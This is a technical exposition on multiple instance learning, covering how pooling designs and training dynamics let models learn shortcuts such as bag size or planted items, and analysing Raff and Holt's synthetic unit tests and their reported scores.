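Ilse and colleagues objected that operators such as the mean and the maximum are fixed in advance. They proposed a weighted average in which a small network determines the weights:

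$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k\mathbf{h}_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_k = \mathbf{w}^\top\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)$$

Here w and V are learned parameters, and the formula for aₖ is a *softmax*. Ilse and colleagues state that the weights must sum to 1 "to be invariant to the size of a bag".

Duplicating every instance in a bag leaves the result unchanged. The denominator doubles, so each copy gets half the original weight, and the two copies together contribute as much as the original instance did. *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (2019) proves the corresponding result for graph networks, treats the lost count as a defect, and proposes changes to restore it. Restoring the count makes sense for a graph task that depends on the number of neighbours, but under the standard rule it would give the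 model a possible shortcut.

But invariance to duplication is not invariance to bag size. If the softmax gives a witness r times the weight of each background instance, the total weight on a single witness in a bag of n is

$$\frac{r}{r+n-1}$$

With r = 100, the witness gets 92% of the weight in a bag of 10 and 9% in a bag of 1,000. The summary changes with the number of background instances even though the witness is the same. If g calls a bag positive only when the witness has more than half the weight, it will call a positive bag negative when there are 100 or more background instances. This violates the standard rule and makes the model vulnerable to the padding trick from malware detection.

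Lowering the threshold in g or increasing r postpones the problem. In the formula above, tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the scores cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values in w. This limits r in any trained model, and a large enough bag will dilute the witness. Ilse and colleagues' *gated* version multiplies each tanh value by a second learned value between 0 and 1, so its scores are also bounded. *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), on mapping land cover, instead uses GELU, an activation function with no upper limit. This removes the limit on r, but for any finite r, the witness is still diluted as n grows.

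Foulds and Frank described a similar weighted average in 2010, using instance probabilities instead of embeddings. They noted that it closely approximates the standard rule if positive instances have a large weight and all others have weights near zero. The formula shows that the weight of positive instances must be large compared with the bag size.

With attention, as with the mean, the noise in the pooled embedding depends on bag size. If the background instances are standard normal and the weights don't depend on the embeddings, the expected squared length of the weighted average is the embedding dimension d times the sum of the squared weights, which is d/n for n equally weighted instances. This relation weakens when attention concentrates on a few instances, but background bags contain no witness to concentrate on.

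### Self-attention

In *self-attention*, the mechanism at the core of transformers, every instance receives information from all the others before the final pooling. One common form is

$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

where vⱼ is a learned transformation of instance j, and the weights αᵢⱼ come from a softmax over j that compares instance i with each of the others. As before, duplicating the bag halves the weight of each copy, so every instance ends up with the same new embedding. The new embeddings then occur twice, and a mean, max or attention step at the end gives the same summary as for the original bag. A sum gives double.

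Self-attention can undo the restrictions of the pooling step that follows it. Max pooling alone gives the same result for {a, b} and {a, a, b}. In the last row of the table, each instance first adds the bag's average to its own embedding. The maximum is then (1.50, 1.50) for {a, b} and (1.67, 1.33) for {a, a, b}, so the model can read proportions from it.

It can also detect absolute size if the bag includes an item that isn't duplicated with the rest. Transformers often add such an item, a learned *class token* from which they produce the final answer. If the token gives equal weight to itself and every instance, it gives itself one third of its attention in {a, b} and one fifth in {a, a, b, b}, so the model can tell the two bags apart.

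### A free layer after pooling

Pooling determines what information reaches g, which then weighs that information for or against a positive label. Raff and Holt trace a widespread design flaw to this step. If g is an ordinary neural-network layer, it can give a pooled feature a negative weight, so the absence of an item counts as evidence for a positive label.

Suppose every healthy slide in a training set has an ink mark and no cancer slide does. Max pooling produces two features, z₁ for tumour and z₂ for ink, each 1 if the slide contains it and 0 otherwise. The intended rule gives a slide the score z₁ − 0.5 and classifies it as cancerous if the score is above zero. The score 0.5 − z₂ works equally well on the training slides. It is positive unless the slide has ink, so it would misclassify an unmarked healthy slide as cancerous and a marked cancer slide as healthy.

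A model that takes the maximum of the instance scores cannot learn this rule:

$$\text{score}(X) = \max_{x\in X} h(x)$$

A model with max pooling can give ink a very low score, but this doesn't affect the maximum when another tile scores higher. To classify an unmarked slide as positive, the model has to give a high score to at least one of its tiles. That tile can't be ordinary background, because the same background occurs in healthy slides and would make them positive too. More generally, adding an instance to a bag can never lower the bag's largest score, as the standard rule requires.

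Raff and Holt compare two networks, mi-Net and MI-Net. The first takes the maximum of the instance scores, while the second, which its designers presented as an improvement, combines the instances first and has an unconstrained final layer. According to Raff and Holt, Ilse and colleagues' attention model has the same flaw as MI-Net, as do widely used MIL models based on graph networks, transformers and Hopfield networks (a type of network that works as an associative memory). They support this with synthetic tests and with reasoning from the models' designs.

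One reason for adding the layer, according to Ilse and colleagues, is that a model trained without instance labels may classify instances poorly, and those errors carry over to the bag label. They also expect vanishing gradients when a model is trained through a maximum over instances, meaning that the signal used to adjust the model becomes too weak. Earlier work they cite favours pooling embeddings for accurate bag labels. However, the ink rule also labels bags accurately when they resemble the training bags.

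Some tasks also need a layer after pooling. A single segment isn't enough to tell whether a photograph shows a beach, but z_sand + z_water − 1.5 is positive only if both sand and water are present. A negative weight can also be correct. Foulds and Frank define a desert scene as one with sand and no water, for which z_sand − z_water − 0.5 works. But leaving the sign of the weights free is a mistake when the standard rule is known to hold.

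Taking the maximum of instance scores doesn't prevent every shortcut either. If an irrelevant item occurs only in positive training bags, the model can treat it as a witness.

A model with a free layer can also score a single instance by passing it through f and g without any others. Liu and Ji (2024) propose this in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* as an alternative to using attention weights as instance scores, since those weights are trained to produce good bag summaries. They prove that if a model labels every possible bag correctly, its instance labels are correct too. Their intuition is that a bag filled with copies of one instance should have the same label as that instance.

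The ink rule shows how much depends on "every possible bag". A plain background tile has no ink, so the rule 0.5 − z₂ gives it a positive score on its own. Liu and Ji also warn that g is trained only on pooled embeddings, and they add a learned correction for single instances. For example, with mean pooling and 512 standard normal coordinates, g would be trained on embeddings of background bags of 100 with squared lengths near 5, but a single background instance has a squared length near 512.

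### The older kernels

Before neural networks dominated the field, many MIL methods used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a linear boundary. A *kernel* is a function that measures the similarity of two objects as the inner product of their feature lists, often without computing the lists. *Multi-Instance Kernels* (Gartner, Flach and colleagues, 2002) introduced kernels that compare whole bags.

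Their *set kernel* adds up the similarities between all pairs of instances from two bags. If k(x, y) is the similarity of two instances and φ(x) is the feature list behind kᵖ, the similarity raised to a power p, then

$$K(X,Y) = \sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y}k(x,y)^p = \Big(\sum_{x\in X}\varphi(x)\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{y\in Y}\varphi(y)\Big)$$

Foulds and Frank use this identity to show that the method is equivalent to summing the instance features in each bag and training a linear classifier on the sums. The set kernel is therefore sum pooling with an unconstrained linear layer. If every instance has only one feature, equal to 1, a bag's sum is its size, and the classifier can separate large bags from small ones even though all the instances are identical. Dividing each sum by the bag size turns the set kernel into mean pooling.

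The power p lets the sum imitate a maximum. Suppose a linear score gives every witness at least 1 and every background instance between 0 and 0.9. After the scores are raised to the power p, a positive bag still has a sum of at least 1, while a negative bag of m instances has a sum of at most m × 0.9ᵖ. For bags of up to 100 instances, p = 44 keeps the negative sum below 1, and for bags of up to 1,000, p = 66 is enough. Gartner and colleagues proved that a large enough p always works if the instances are separable, but this only means that a correct classifier exists. As Foulds and Frank point out, the method does not use the standard rule, so nothing in training favours that classifier over one that uses bag size.

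The *minimax kernel* keeps only the lowest and highest value of each feature, and then applies an ordinary kernel to this list of 2d numbers:

$$s(X) = \big(\min x_1,\ldots,\min x_d,\;\max x_1,\ldots,\max x_d\big)$$

Pooling that keeps each feature's minimum and maximum gives identical summaries for {a, b}, {a, a, b} and {a, a, b, b}, so it discards both counts and proportions. With continuous features, though, the average gap between the minimum and maximum grows with bag size. For a standard normal feature, it is 3.08 in a bag of 10 and 5.02 in a bag of 100. A linear classifier can compute the gap by subtracting the minimum from the maximum.

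The minimax summary also does not record which values belong to the same instance. Suppose the witness is a cell nucleus that is both large and dark. A bag with one large pale nucleus and one small dark one has the same minimum and maximum size and darkness as a bag with one small pale nucleus and one large dark one. Only the second bag contains a witness, but the kernel cannot distinguish the two. A network that learns f can avoid this by computing a "large and dark" feature for each nucleus before pooling.

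## Why training settles on the easier signal

Many of the designs above can represent both the intended concept and a shortcut, so which one a model learns depends on training. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error on the training labels. The *gradient* gives the direction and size of each adjustment. If a tumour detector and a tile counter would both predict the training labels, the loss does not favour the detector. Training then tends towards whichever rule lowers the loss sooner or needs smaller parameters.

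Researchers established this preference mainly on ordinary inputs, each with its own label, in experiments that date from 2020 to 2023.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label. A feature counted as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to make full use of it. In one dataset, a single threshold on one coordinate predicted the label correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates could predict it perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because positive and negative examples alternated along each one in seven bands.

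Small neural networks trained on this data reached about 95% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues randomised the simple coordinate, accuracy fell to 50%, while randomising all the complex ones made no difference. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple coordinate reached 100%, so they were capable of learning the complex ones.

The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

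These datasets are artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work used semi-synthetic data, where features are easier to define, because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define a feature for networks with one hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks.

### Predictive features and available features

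A model can also come to rely on a feature because it takes up more of the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They generated inputs of 100 numbers that encoded a core feature, which indicated the right class 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature. They varied the shortcut feature's predictivity and how strongly it appeared in the input.

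Their measure of bias compares a model's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1, and one of their networks scored 0.53. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong as the core feature, the bias grew as they added layers. Linear models showed little bias.

Hermann and colleagues count repeating a feature as one way of making it stronger. Their image test used the colours of a circle and a square as features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle's colour than the square's when the circle covered more of the picture, even if its colour was the less reliable guide to the label. By this measure, a texture that fills 600 tiles of a slide is far more available than a tumour that fills one.

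### The margin account

Simplicity and availability explain what a network learns first, but a network could still switch to a better feature later. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied why it may never switch, even when a perfect feature is available and just as simple.

Each of the 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The rest were noise. A linear model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples and less than 40% on the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

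*Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, depends on the *margin*, which is the model's score multiplied by the true label, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, training with this loss moves it towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. A weight of 1 on the perfect feature gives every example the required margin, and the sum of squared weights is 1. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it is enough for the examples it classifies correctly, and the sum is only 0.01, but the exceptions get a margin of −1.

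The model can correct the exceptions by memorising their noise. With k exceptions and d noise coordinates, raising each exception's margin by 2 adds about 4k/d to the squared norm of the weights. For 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples and 10,000 noise coordinates, this is 0.004. The total is about 0.02 including the shortcut's weight, which must grow to offset the noise that memorising adds to the other examples. Using the perfect feature alone requires a squared norm fifty times as large.

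Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss to penalise large margins, which encourages similar margins on all examples. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the penalty.

### A revision from 2026

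Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how fast a network learns different patterns, to analyse linear networks trained on clustered data. Most examples in this data belong to clusters that share the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters of exceptions.

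Suppose each class has one cluster with 45% of all examples and one with 5%. The cluster centres lie 3 units from the origin in perpendicular directions, and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster. The formulas of Lim and colleagues imply that the network learns the large cluster's direction about 3.5 times as fast as the small cluster's. After training with squared error, the large cluster's direction still has 2.6 times the weight. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio of final weights falls to 1.02. The lasting advantage depends on variation within the clusters. Hermann and colleagues assumed this variation was small when they proved that linear networks have no availability bias.

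Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong margin penalty leads to the same balance of weights as squared error, so the shortcut keeps its advantage. Puli and colleagues proved that equal margins force a linear model to use only the perfect feature, but in their setup that feature has exactly the same size in every example, which makes equal margins possible. Where features vary within a cluster, a linear model generally cannot equalise the margins. The penalty may still help, as it did on Waterbirds, but it is not guaranteed to.

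Tests with ResNet-18 on bird and face photographs agreed with the theory. The labels that matched the shortcut aligned more closely than the true labels with the patterns the network learns fastest.

### One gradient step on a bag

Group labels add a further difficulty because the gradient must pass through pooling before it reaches any instance. Suppose a model pools instance scores uₖ into a bag score S, which it converts into a probability P of a positive label. Under cross-entropy, one training step pushes S up or down in proportion to Y − P, where Y is the bag's label. Each instance score receives this push multiplied by a factor that depends on the pooling.

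| Pooling | Factor for instance k | One witness among 1,000 instances, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/n | 0.001 |
| Max | 1 for the highest score, 0 for all others | 1 if it happens to score highest, a chance of 1 in 1,000 |
| Attention | Its weight aₖ | About 0.001 |

All instances share the same function f, so pushing one tile's score up or down also changes the scores of similar tiles in other slides. At each step, the model learns the net effect of these pushes over many bags.

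Suppose a model uses mean pooling, half the slides are positive, and P starts at 0.5 for every slide. The first training step then changes each feature's weight in proportion to the difference between the feature's average share in positive and in negative slides. That difference is 0.001 for a witness that makes up one tile in 1,000 in positive slides and is absent from negative ones. It is 0.3 for a harmless texture that covers 60% of the tiles in positive slides and 30% in negative ones, so the texture's weight changes 300 times as much as the witness's.

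The witness may not catch up later, because once the texture predicts most labels, Y − P is close to zero for most slides. A positive slide with P = 0.99 produces a push of 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start, and the witness still receives only a thousandth of that push.

With sum pooling, every tile receives the full gradient, including the witness. In the hospital example, 80% of the cancer slides and 20% of the healthy ones have 100 tiles and the rest have 10, so cancer slides average 82 tiles and healthy slides average 28. The sum of a feature that equals 1 for every tile therefore differs by 54 on average between the classes, while the sum of a feature that equals 1 only for a single witness differs by 1.

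### Max pooling and attention pick favourites

Under max pooling of instance scores, a common texture is a poor shortcut on large slides because both classes contain it, and training on negative slides lowers its score whenever it ranks highest. A tissue fold that occurs only in positive slides is a greater risk. If 90% of the positive slides have 50 tiles with a fold and one tile with tumour, an untrained model with random scores will rank a fold tile first 50 times as often as the tumour tile. Each time, the training step raises the score of folds in all slides, and no negative slide lowers it. Once folds score highest, the tumour tiles in those slides get no gradient, and the model can learn about tumours only from the other 10% of positive slides.

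Attention spreads the push more widely but also reinforces its own choices. If the bag score is the weighted average of the instance scores, S = Σaₖuₖ, then the derivative of S with respect to the attention score sₖ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_k} = a_k\,(u_k - S)$$

In a positive bag, a gradient step therefore raises the attention on instances that score above the current average, but in proportion to the attention they already have. Suppose a fold tile has half the attention and scores 0.1 above the average, while a tumour tile has 0.0005 of the attention and scores 1 above it. The derivative is 0.05 for the fold and 0.0005 for the tumour. The tumour tile is better evidence, but it gets one hundredth of the increase because the model started with little attention on it.

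### What happens to attention in real training

*ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that attention concentrates on few tiles, but finds that it keeps shifting during training. The paper compares the attention weights on the same slide after successive rounds of training, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The weights kept changing between rounds with several attention-based models and two public slide collections. The evidence consists of curves for individual slides, so it does not show how large the shifts are on average. The calculation above implies instead that attention would settle early and stay on the same tiles. One likely reason for the difference is that the calculation follows a single bag. In real training, all slides share the attention network, so a step on one slide can change which tiles get the most attention on another.

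Ye and colleagues attribute the concentration of attention to the exponential function in the softmax. Attention scores of 6 and 2 give weights in a ratio of 55 to 1. Weights proportional to the sigmoid of each score, which levels off at 1, would have a ratio of 1.13 to 1. Using the sigmoid directly made training worse, so they apply it in a second, slowly changing copy of the attention network and train the main network to stay close to that copy. Adding this to the attention model of Ilse and colleagues raised its AUC from 0.945 to 0.967 on CAMELYON-16, a collection of lymph-node slides.

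They also counted the cancer slides in CAMELYON-16 on which a model's attention covered every tumour region. The share was 55% for their own model, 47% to 50% for four others, and 3% for TransMIL, a transformer-based model. Yet TransMIL's AUC for the slide labels was 0.943 with the better of two sets of tile features. A region counts as missed if its attention is below half of the slide's maximum, so concentrated attention can lower the count even when it is on real tumour. Low coverage therefore does not prove that TransMIL used a shortcut. Steadier attention would not prevent a shortcut either, because a sigmoid spreads weight over fold tiles as readily as over tumour tiles.

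### When bag labels can teach instance labels

Jang and Kwon examine which designs can learn to label instances in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (NeurIPS 2024). They use a standard definition of learnability, under which a learner with enough data comes close, with high probability, to the best result its class of rules allows. They assume that the model can learn the bag labels and that all bags have the same size. Their main condition is that the lowest achievable error on bags equals the sum of the lowest achievable errors on instances, or a weighted sum if the instances depend on one another.

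They conclude from this that models which pool embeddings, with or without attention, cannot guarantee correct instance labels. Models that pool instance predictions can do so if the instances in a bag are independent. They recommend *conjunctive pooling* for the general case, which makes a prediction for each instance from its own features and then averages the predictions with attention weights.

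Their experiment used bags of ten handwritten digits whose label depended on which digits were present.

| Model | AUC for bags | AUC for instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (Ilse and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| TransMIL | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The experiment is good evidence that a model's design affects how much worse its instance labels are than its bag labels. The positive theorem is less secure, because its proof treats the loss of a weighted average of predictions as equal to the weighted average of their losses, which is not true in general for cross-entropy. If two instances in a positive bag have predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of their average is 0.69, but the average of their losses is 1.20.

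The assumptions also exclude the shortcuts discussed here. Counting instances doesn't help a model when all bags are the same size, and folds and tumours cannot keep appearing together when instances are independent. But if folds occur in every positive bag and in no negative one, even a conjunctive model can treat the folds as witnesses.

### Would more data solve the problem?

A large enough training set might expose any shortcut, and the margin account partly supports this. In the example with 10,000 noise coordinates, memorising 10 exceptions took very little weight, but the weight needed grows with the number of exceptions. At around 2,500, it would match the weight needed to use the perfect feature, and the shortcut would lose its advantage. The theorem of Puli and colleagues likewise applies only while the exceptions are few compared with the number of input dimensions.

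The number of exceptions to the shortcut is therefore what matters, and slide collections have few. According to Ye and colleagues, these collections usually contain only a few hundred training slides. If half of 500 slides are positive and 2% of those lack the shortcut, there are five exceptions, each with thousands of tiles whose peculiarities a model could memorise. A hundred times as many slides would provide 500 exceptions. But if the shortcut holds for every slide from a hospital, collecting more slides there will not add any exceptions.

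A model may rely on a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough data to learn the complex features, and 5% of the examples contradicted the simple feature, but the networks still relied on the simple one. Lim and colleagues' result describes the limit of unlimited data, where larger clusters still have an advantage.

More data can strengthen a shortcut when witnesses are hard to recognise, because size is then useful evidence. If half of the hospital's slides are positive and the tiles carry no information about the label, a large slide in the example above has an 80% chance of being positive. More slides from the same hospital would only make a model's estimate of that chance more precise. Adding an equal number of slides from a hospital with the opposite pattern would lower the chance to 50% and make size useless on its own. But a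 model that could recognise each hospital by its staining could still learn a separate size rule for each.

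## Synthetic tests that plant a false signal

Testing a model on more slides from the same source cannot expose a shortcut that holds throughout that source. With synthetic bags, an experimenter can build a false signal into the training data and reverse it at test time. Raff and Holt designed three tests that do this, which they call algorithmic unit tests, after the small automated checks programmers run on software. *mil-benchmarks* (2021) had already generated synthetic bags from three standard image collections under several labelling rules, but according to Raff and Holt it did not check whether a model had broken the rule behind the labels.

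Each training set contains a false signal that is easy to learn and a true one that is somewhat harder. At test time the false signal changes, while the true one still gives every bag its correct label. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data.

Each instance in these tests is a list of 16 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. The distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 for background instances, and a different mean or variance for the other kinds of instance.

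### Test 1: an item that marks negative bags

The first test uses the standard rule. Every bag contains background instances, and a positive bag also contains one to four witnesses. Each witness comes from one of two distributions, chosen with equal probability. One has mean 0 and variance 3, so its values are more spread out than the background's. The other has mean 1 and variance 1.

In training, each negative bag gets one extra item whose 16 numbers are all close to −10. At test time, the extra item goes into the positive bags instead. Under the standard rule it is a background item, so moving it changes no label.

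Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly: "at least one witness" and "no planted item". The second is much easier to learn because the squares of a planted item's numbers add up to about 1,600, compared with 16 on average for a background instance and 48 for a witness of the more spread-out type. At test time, the second rule gives every bag the wrong label.

Four neural networks failed this test: MI-Net, the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, TransMIL and GNN-MIL, which uses a graph network. Each had a training AUC of 1.000 but a test AUC of 0.000, and misclassified all 10,000 test bags. All four have the free layer after pooling that lets a model treat an absence as evidence. The older mi-Net, which has no such layer, passed with a test AUC of 1.000. So did CausalMIL, a recent model designed around the standard rule.

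A model that scores 0.000 may still have learned something about witnesses. The positive test bags contain both witnesses and the planted item, so a model that had learned both signals would still score them low if it gave the planted item enough weight. Scores on test bags with no planted items would distinguish such a model from one that had learned only the planted signal, but Raff and Holt don't report them for this test.

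Passing the test also doesn't mean that a model has learned the whole concept. If a model detected one sort of witness perfectly and the other not at all, about 23% of positive bags would contain only the sort it misses. Even if it ranked those at random against negative bags, its AUC would be 0.88. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* reports this kind of gap for bags of handwritten digits with easy and hard positives. On mixed test bags, the networks had very high bag AUCs but very low instance AUCs. Splitting the test set showed that they had learned only one kind of positive. Both AUCs were high on bags with only that kind and very low on bags with only the other.

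### Test 2: two required kinds

In the second test, a positive bag must contain two kinds of instance. The numbers in one kind are close to 2 and those in the other are close to 3, both with variance 0.1. I call instances of either kind *concept items*.

A negative bag contains one concept item, equally likely to be of either kind. A positive bag contains one to four concept items of each kind, in equal numbers, so it has two, four, six or eight in total. Every bag also contains one to ten background instances. The planted item is the same as in test 1 and again moves from the negative bags to the positive ones at test time.

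Raff and Holt describe this as a test of the threshold-based rule, but both thresholds are 1, so it tests only a special case, the two-concept rule. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) uses the term "generalized multi-instance learning" for the same requirement, that a positive bag contain instances of every concept. A model can apply this rule without counting instances, so one that passes the test might still be unable to learn a rule such as "at least three tumour tiles".

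### Test 3: a frequency that reverses

The third test also uses the two-concept rule, but with kinds of items whose numbers lie close to −2 and 2, and it has no planted item. In training, a negative bag contains one or two items of a single kind, and a positive bag contains one or two of each. All bags have between one and ten background instances, as in test 2.

Positive training bags therefore have three concept items on average, and negative ones have 1.5. At test time the positive bags stay the same, but the negative bags contain 35 to 40 concept items of one kind. They remain negative because they lack the other kind. A model that treats a large number of concept items as evidence for a positive label will rank these negative bags above the positive ones.

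The test targets models that do not distinguish between the two kinds. Raff and Holt note that such a model still fits the general idea of MIL, since it detects the presence of something. However, it does not account for the label's dependence on two different things.

### The scores

Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags for 20 passes and tested it on 10,000. They also tested seven older methods based on support vector machines. Because these are slow to train on large datasets, they used 1,000 training bags for most of them and 200 for MICA and MissSVM. The table gives the training AUC followed by the test AUC for ten of the fourteen models.

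| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.000 | 0.744 → 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.745 → 0.500 | 0.752 → 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 → 0.000 | Unclear | 0.992 → 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.949 → 0.000 | 0.998 → 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.997 → 0.678 | 0.995 → 0.000 |
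| Hopfield | 0.495 → 0.488 | 0.540 → 0.503 | 0.493 → 0.515 |
| MI-SVM | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.887 → 0.828 | 0.875 → 0.518 |
| SIL | 1.000 → 0.998 | 0.861 → 0.732 | 0.778 → 0.180 |
| STK | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.991 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

MI-Net's result on test 2 is unclear because its published test accuracy (0.000) and test AUC (0.827) contradict each other. An accuracy of zero means that every positive bag scored below the decision threshold and every negative bag above it, so the AUC must also be zero. The figures for NSK, another older method, also conflict. Its training accuracy on test 2 is 1.000, which would require an AUC of 1.000, but the published AUC is 0.889.

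The same model often scores very differently on tests 2 and 3. TransMIL and STK reverse completely on test 2 but get a perfect test AUC on test 3. Raff and Holt conclude that both models can learn that two kinds are required, but will use the absence of a planted item if the training data allow it.

STK's results follow from its being a version of the minimax kernel, which keeps only minimums and maximums. When the two kinds of item lie near −2 and 2, a bag that contains both has low minimums and high maximums, and 40 copies of one kind cannot produce both. On the first two tests, the planted item at −10 shows up directly in the minimums.

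NSK, a version of the set kernel, fell from 1.000 to 0.000 on test 3. It has only a linear layer on top of its sums, so it can check that two kinds of item are both present only by adding their amounts, and 35 items of one kind easily outweigh one or two of each.

### What bag size alone would score

Raff and Holt do not report how a size-only baseline would do, but their pseudo-code is enough to work it out. In test 2, the number of background instances is equally likely to be anything from one to ten in every bag. Suppose a positive bag has d more items than a negative bag before the background instances go in. There are 100 equally likely combinations of background numbers for the pair. The negative bag ends up larger in (10 − d)(9 − d)/2 of them, and the two tie in 10 − d. With a tie counting as half a mistake, the baseline's AUC is

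$$\text{AUC}(d) = 1-\frac{(10-d)^2}{200}$$

In training, a negative bag starts with two items, the planted one and one concept item. At test time, it starts with only the concept item, and the planted item goes into the positive bag instead.

| Items of each kind in the positive bag | d in training | AUC | d at test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 4 | 0.82 |
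| 3 | 4 | 0.82 | 6 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.92 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.73 | | 0.85 |

The size-only baseline therefore passes test 2. It does better at test time than in training because moving the planted item makes the positive bags even larger. Its test AUC of 0.85 is higher than that of all fourteen models except attention pooling and NSK, and NSK's figures are doubtful.

A model that uses only bag size would pass test 1 too. The pseudo-code for that test gives no range for the number of background instances. In torchmil, a software library for MIL that includes all three tests, every bag in the *Single Concept Standard dataset* has the same number of background instances, which the user chooses. If the rest follows the pseudo-code, a positive training bag has zero to three more instances than a negative one, so size alone gets an AUC of 0.875. At test time every positive bag is larger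 than every negative bag, so the AUC is 1.000. With one to ten background instances per bag, as in the other tests, the AUC would be 0.63 in training and 0.78 at test time.

Test 3 does catch the size-only baseline. The baseline's AUC falls from about 0.64 in training to 0 at test time, because the largest possible positive test bag has 14 items and the smallest negative one has 36.

### What counting concept items would score

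Bag size is a crude statistic here because background instances add noise to it. A model that can tell concept items from background, but cannot tell the two kinds of concept item apart, could count only the concept items instead.

In test 2, every negative bag has exactly one concept item and every positive bag has at least two, in both the training and test data. The rule "at least two concept items" therefore gets an AUC of 1.000 on both.

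On test 3, a positive training bag has one or two concept items of each of two kinds, so its total is two, three, three or four. A negative bag has one or two in total. The positive bag has more concept items in seven of the eight equally likely combinations, and the two bags tie at two in the other. Ranking bags by this count gives a training AUC of 7.5/8, or about 0.94. At test time, positive bags have two to four concept items and negative bags have 35 to 40, so the AUC falls to 0.

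The share of concept items in the bag does nearly as well as the count on the training data, but its performance also drops sharply on test 3. The next table lists these statistics, again with the training AUC first. The last row is a rule that uses only the most extreme item of one kind.

| Statistic | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag size | 0.73 → 0.85 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Number of concept items | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.00 |
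| Share of concept items | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.00 |
| Most extreme item of one kind | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

All four of these statistics pass test 2 without implementing the two-concept rule, so a pass can't rule out counting. Raff and Holt describe attention pooling as the only model that learns the completely correct solution to test 2, but a perfect score is equally consistent with the rule "at least two concept items". The two rules give different labels to a bag with two items of the same kind and none of the other, and test 2 never produces such a bag.

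Raff and Holt accompany each test with a short proof that a failing model must have learned a forbidden rule. For test 2, they state that only two logical rules can distinguish the training bags, "both kinds present" and "planted item absent". They omit "at least two concept items", which separates the bags just as well. They also omit bag size. Size doesn't separate the bags perfectly, but a model passes with any AUC above 0.5, which an imperfect rule can easily reach.

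The proof for test 3 does mention an imperfect counting rule, "at least three concept items", which labels every negative training bag correctly but misses a quarter of the positive ones. This proof also leaves out bag size, but the omission doesn't change the verdict in this test because a model that relied on size would fail anyway.

The omissions don't weaken the evidence from the failures on test 2 in the same way. A model that used only size or the number of concept items would have a test AUC well above 0.5, so TransMIL's fall to 0.000 must have another cause. The planted item is the obvious one.

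### Extreme values in the older models

MI-SVM is a support vector machine that evaluates each positive bag by its highest-scoring instance. It can't represent the two-concept rule because no single instance shows that both kinds are present, yet its test AUC on test 2 is 0.828.

Raff and Holt's explanation is that the model relies on extreme values. Positive bags contain more concept items, so they are more likely to include one from the far right tail of the distribution around 3. A model that gives higher scores to more extreme items will tend to rank positive bags higher without using the other kind of item.

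We can test this explanation by calculating what such a model should score. Suppose it always ranks items of the kind near 3 above everything else, and ranks them among themselves by how extreme they are. Half the negative bags contain no item of that kind, and the positive bag always wins against those. The other half contain one. If the positive bag has k, the most extreme of the k + 1 items is equally likely to be any of them, so the positive bag wins with probability k/(k + 1). Averaged over k from one to four, this is 0.68. The AUC is therefore

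$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.68 = 0.84$$

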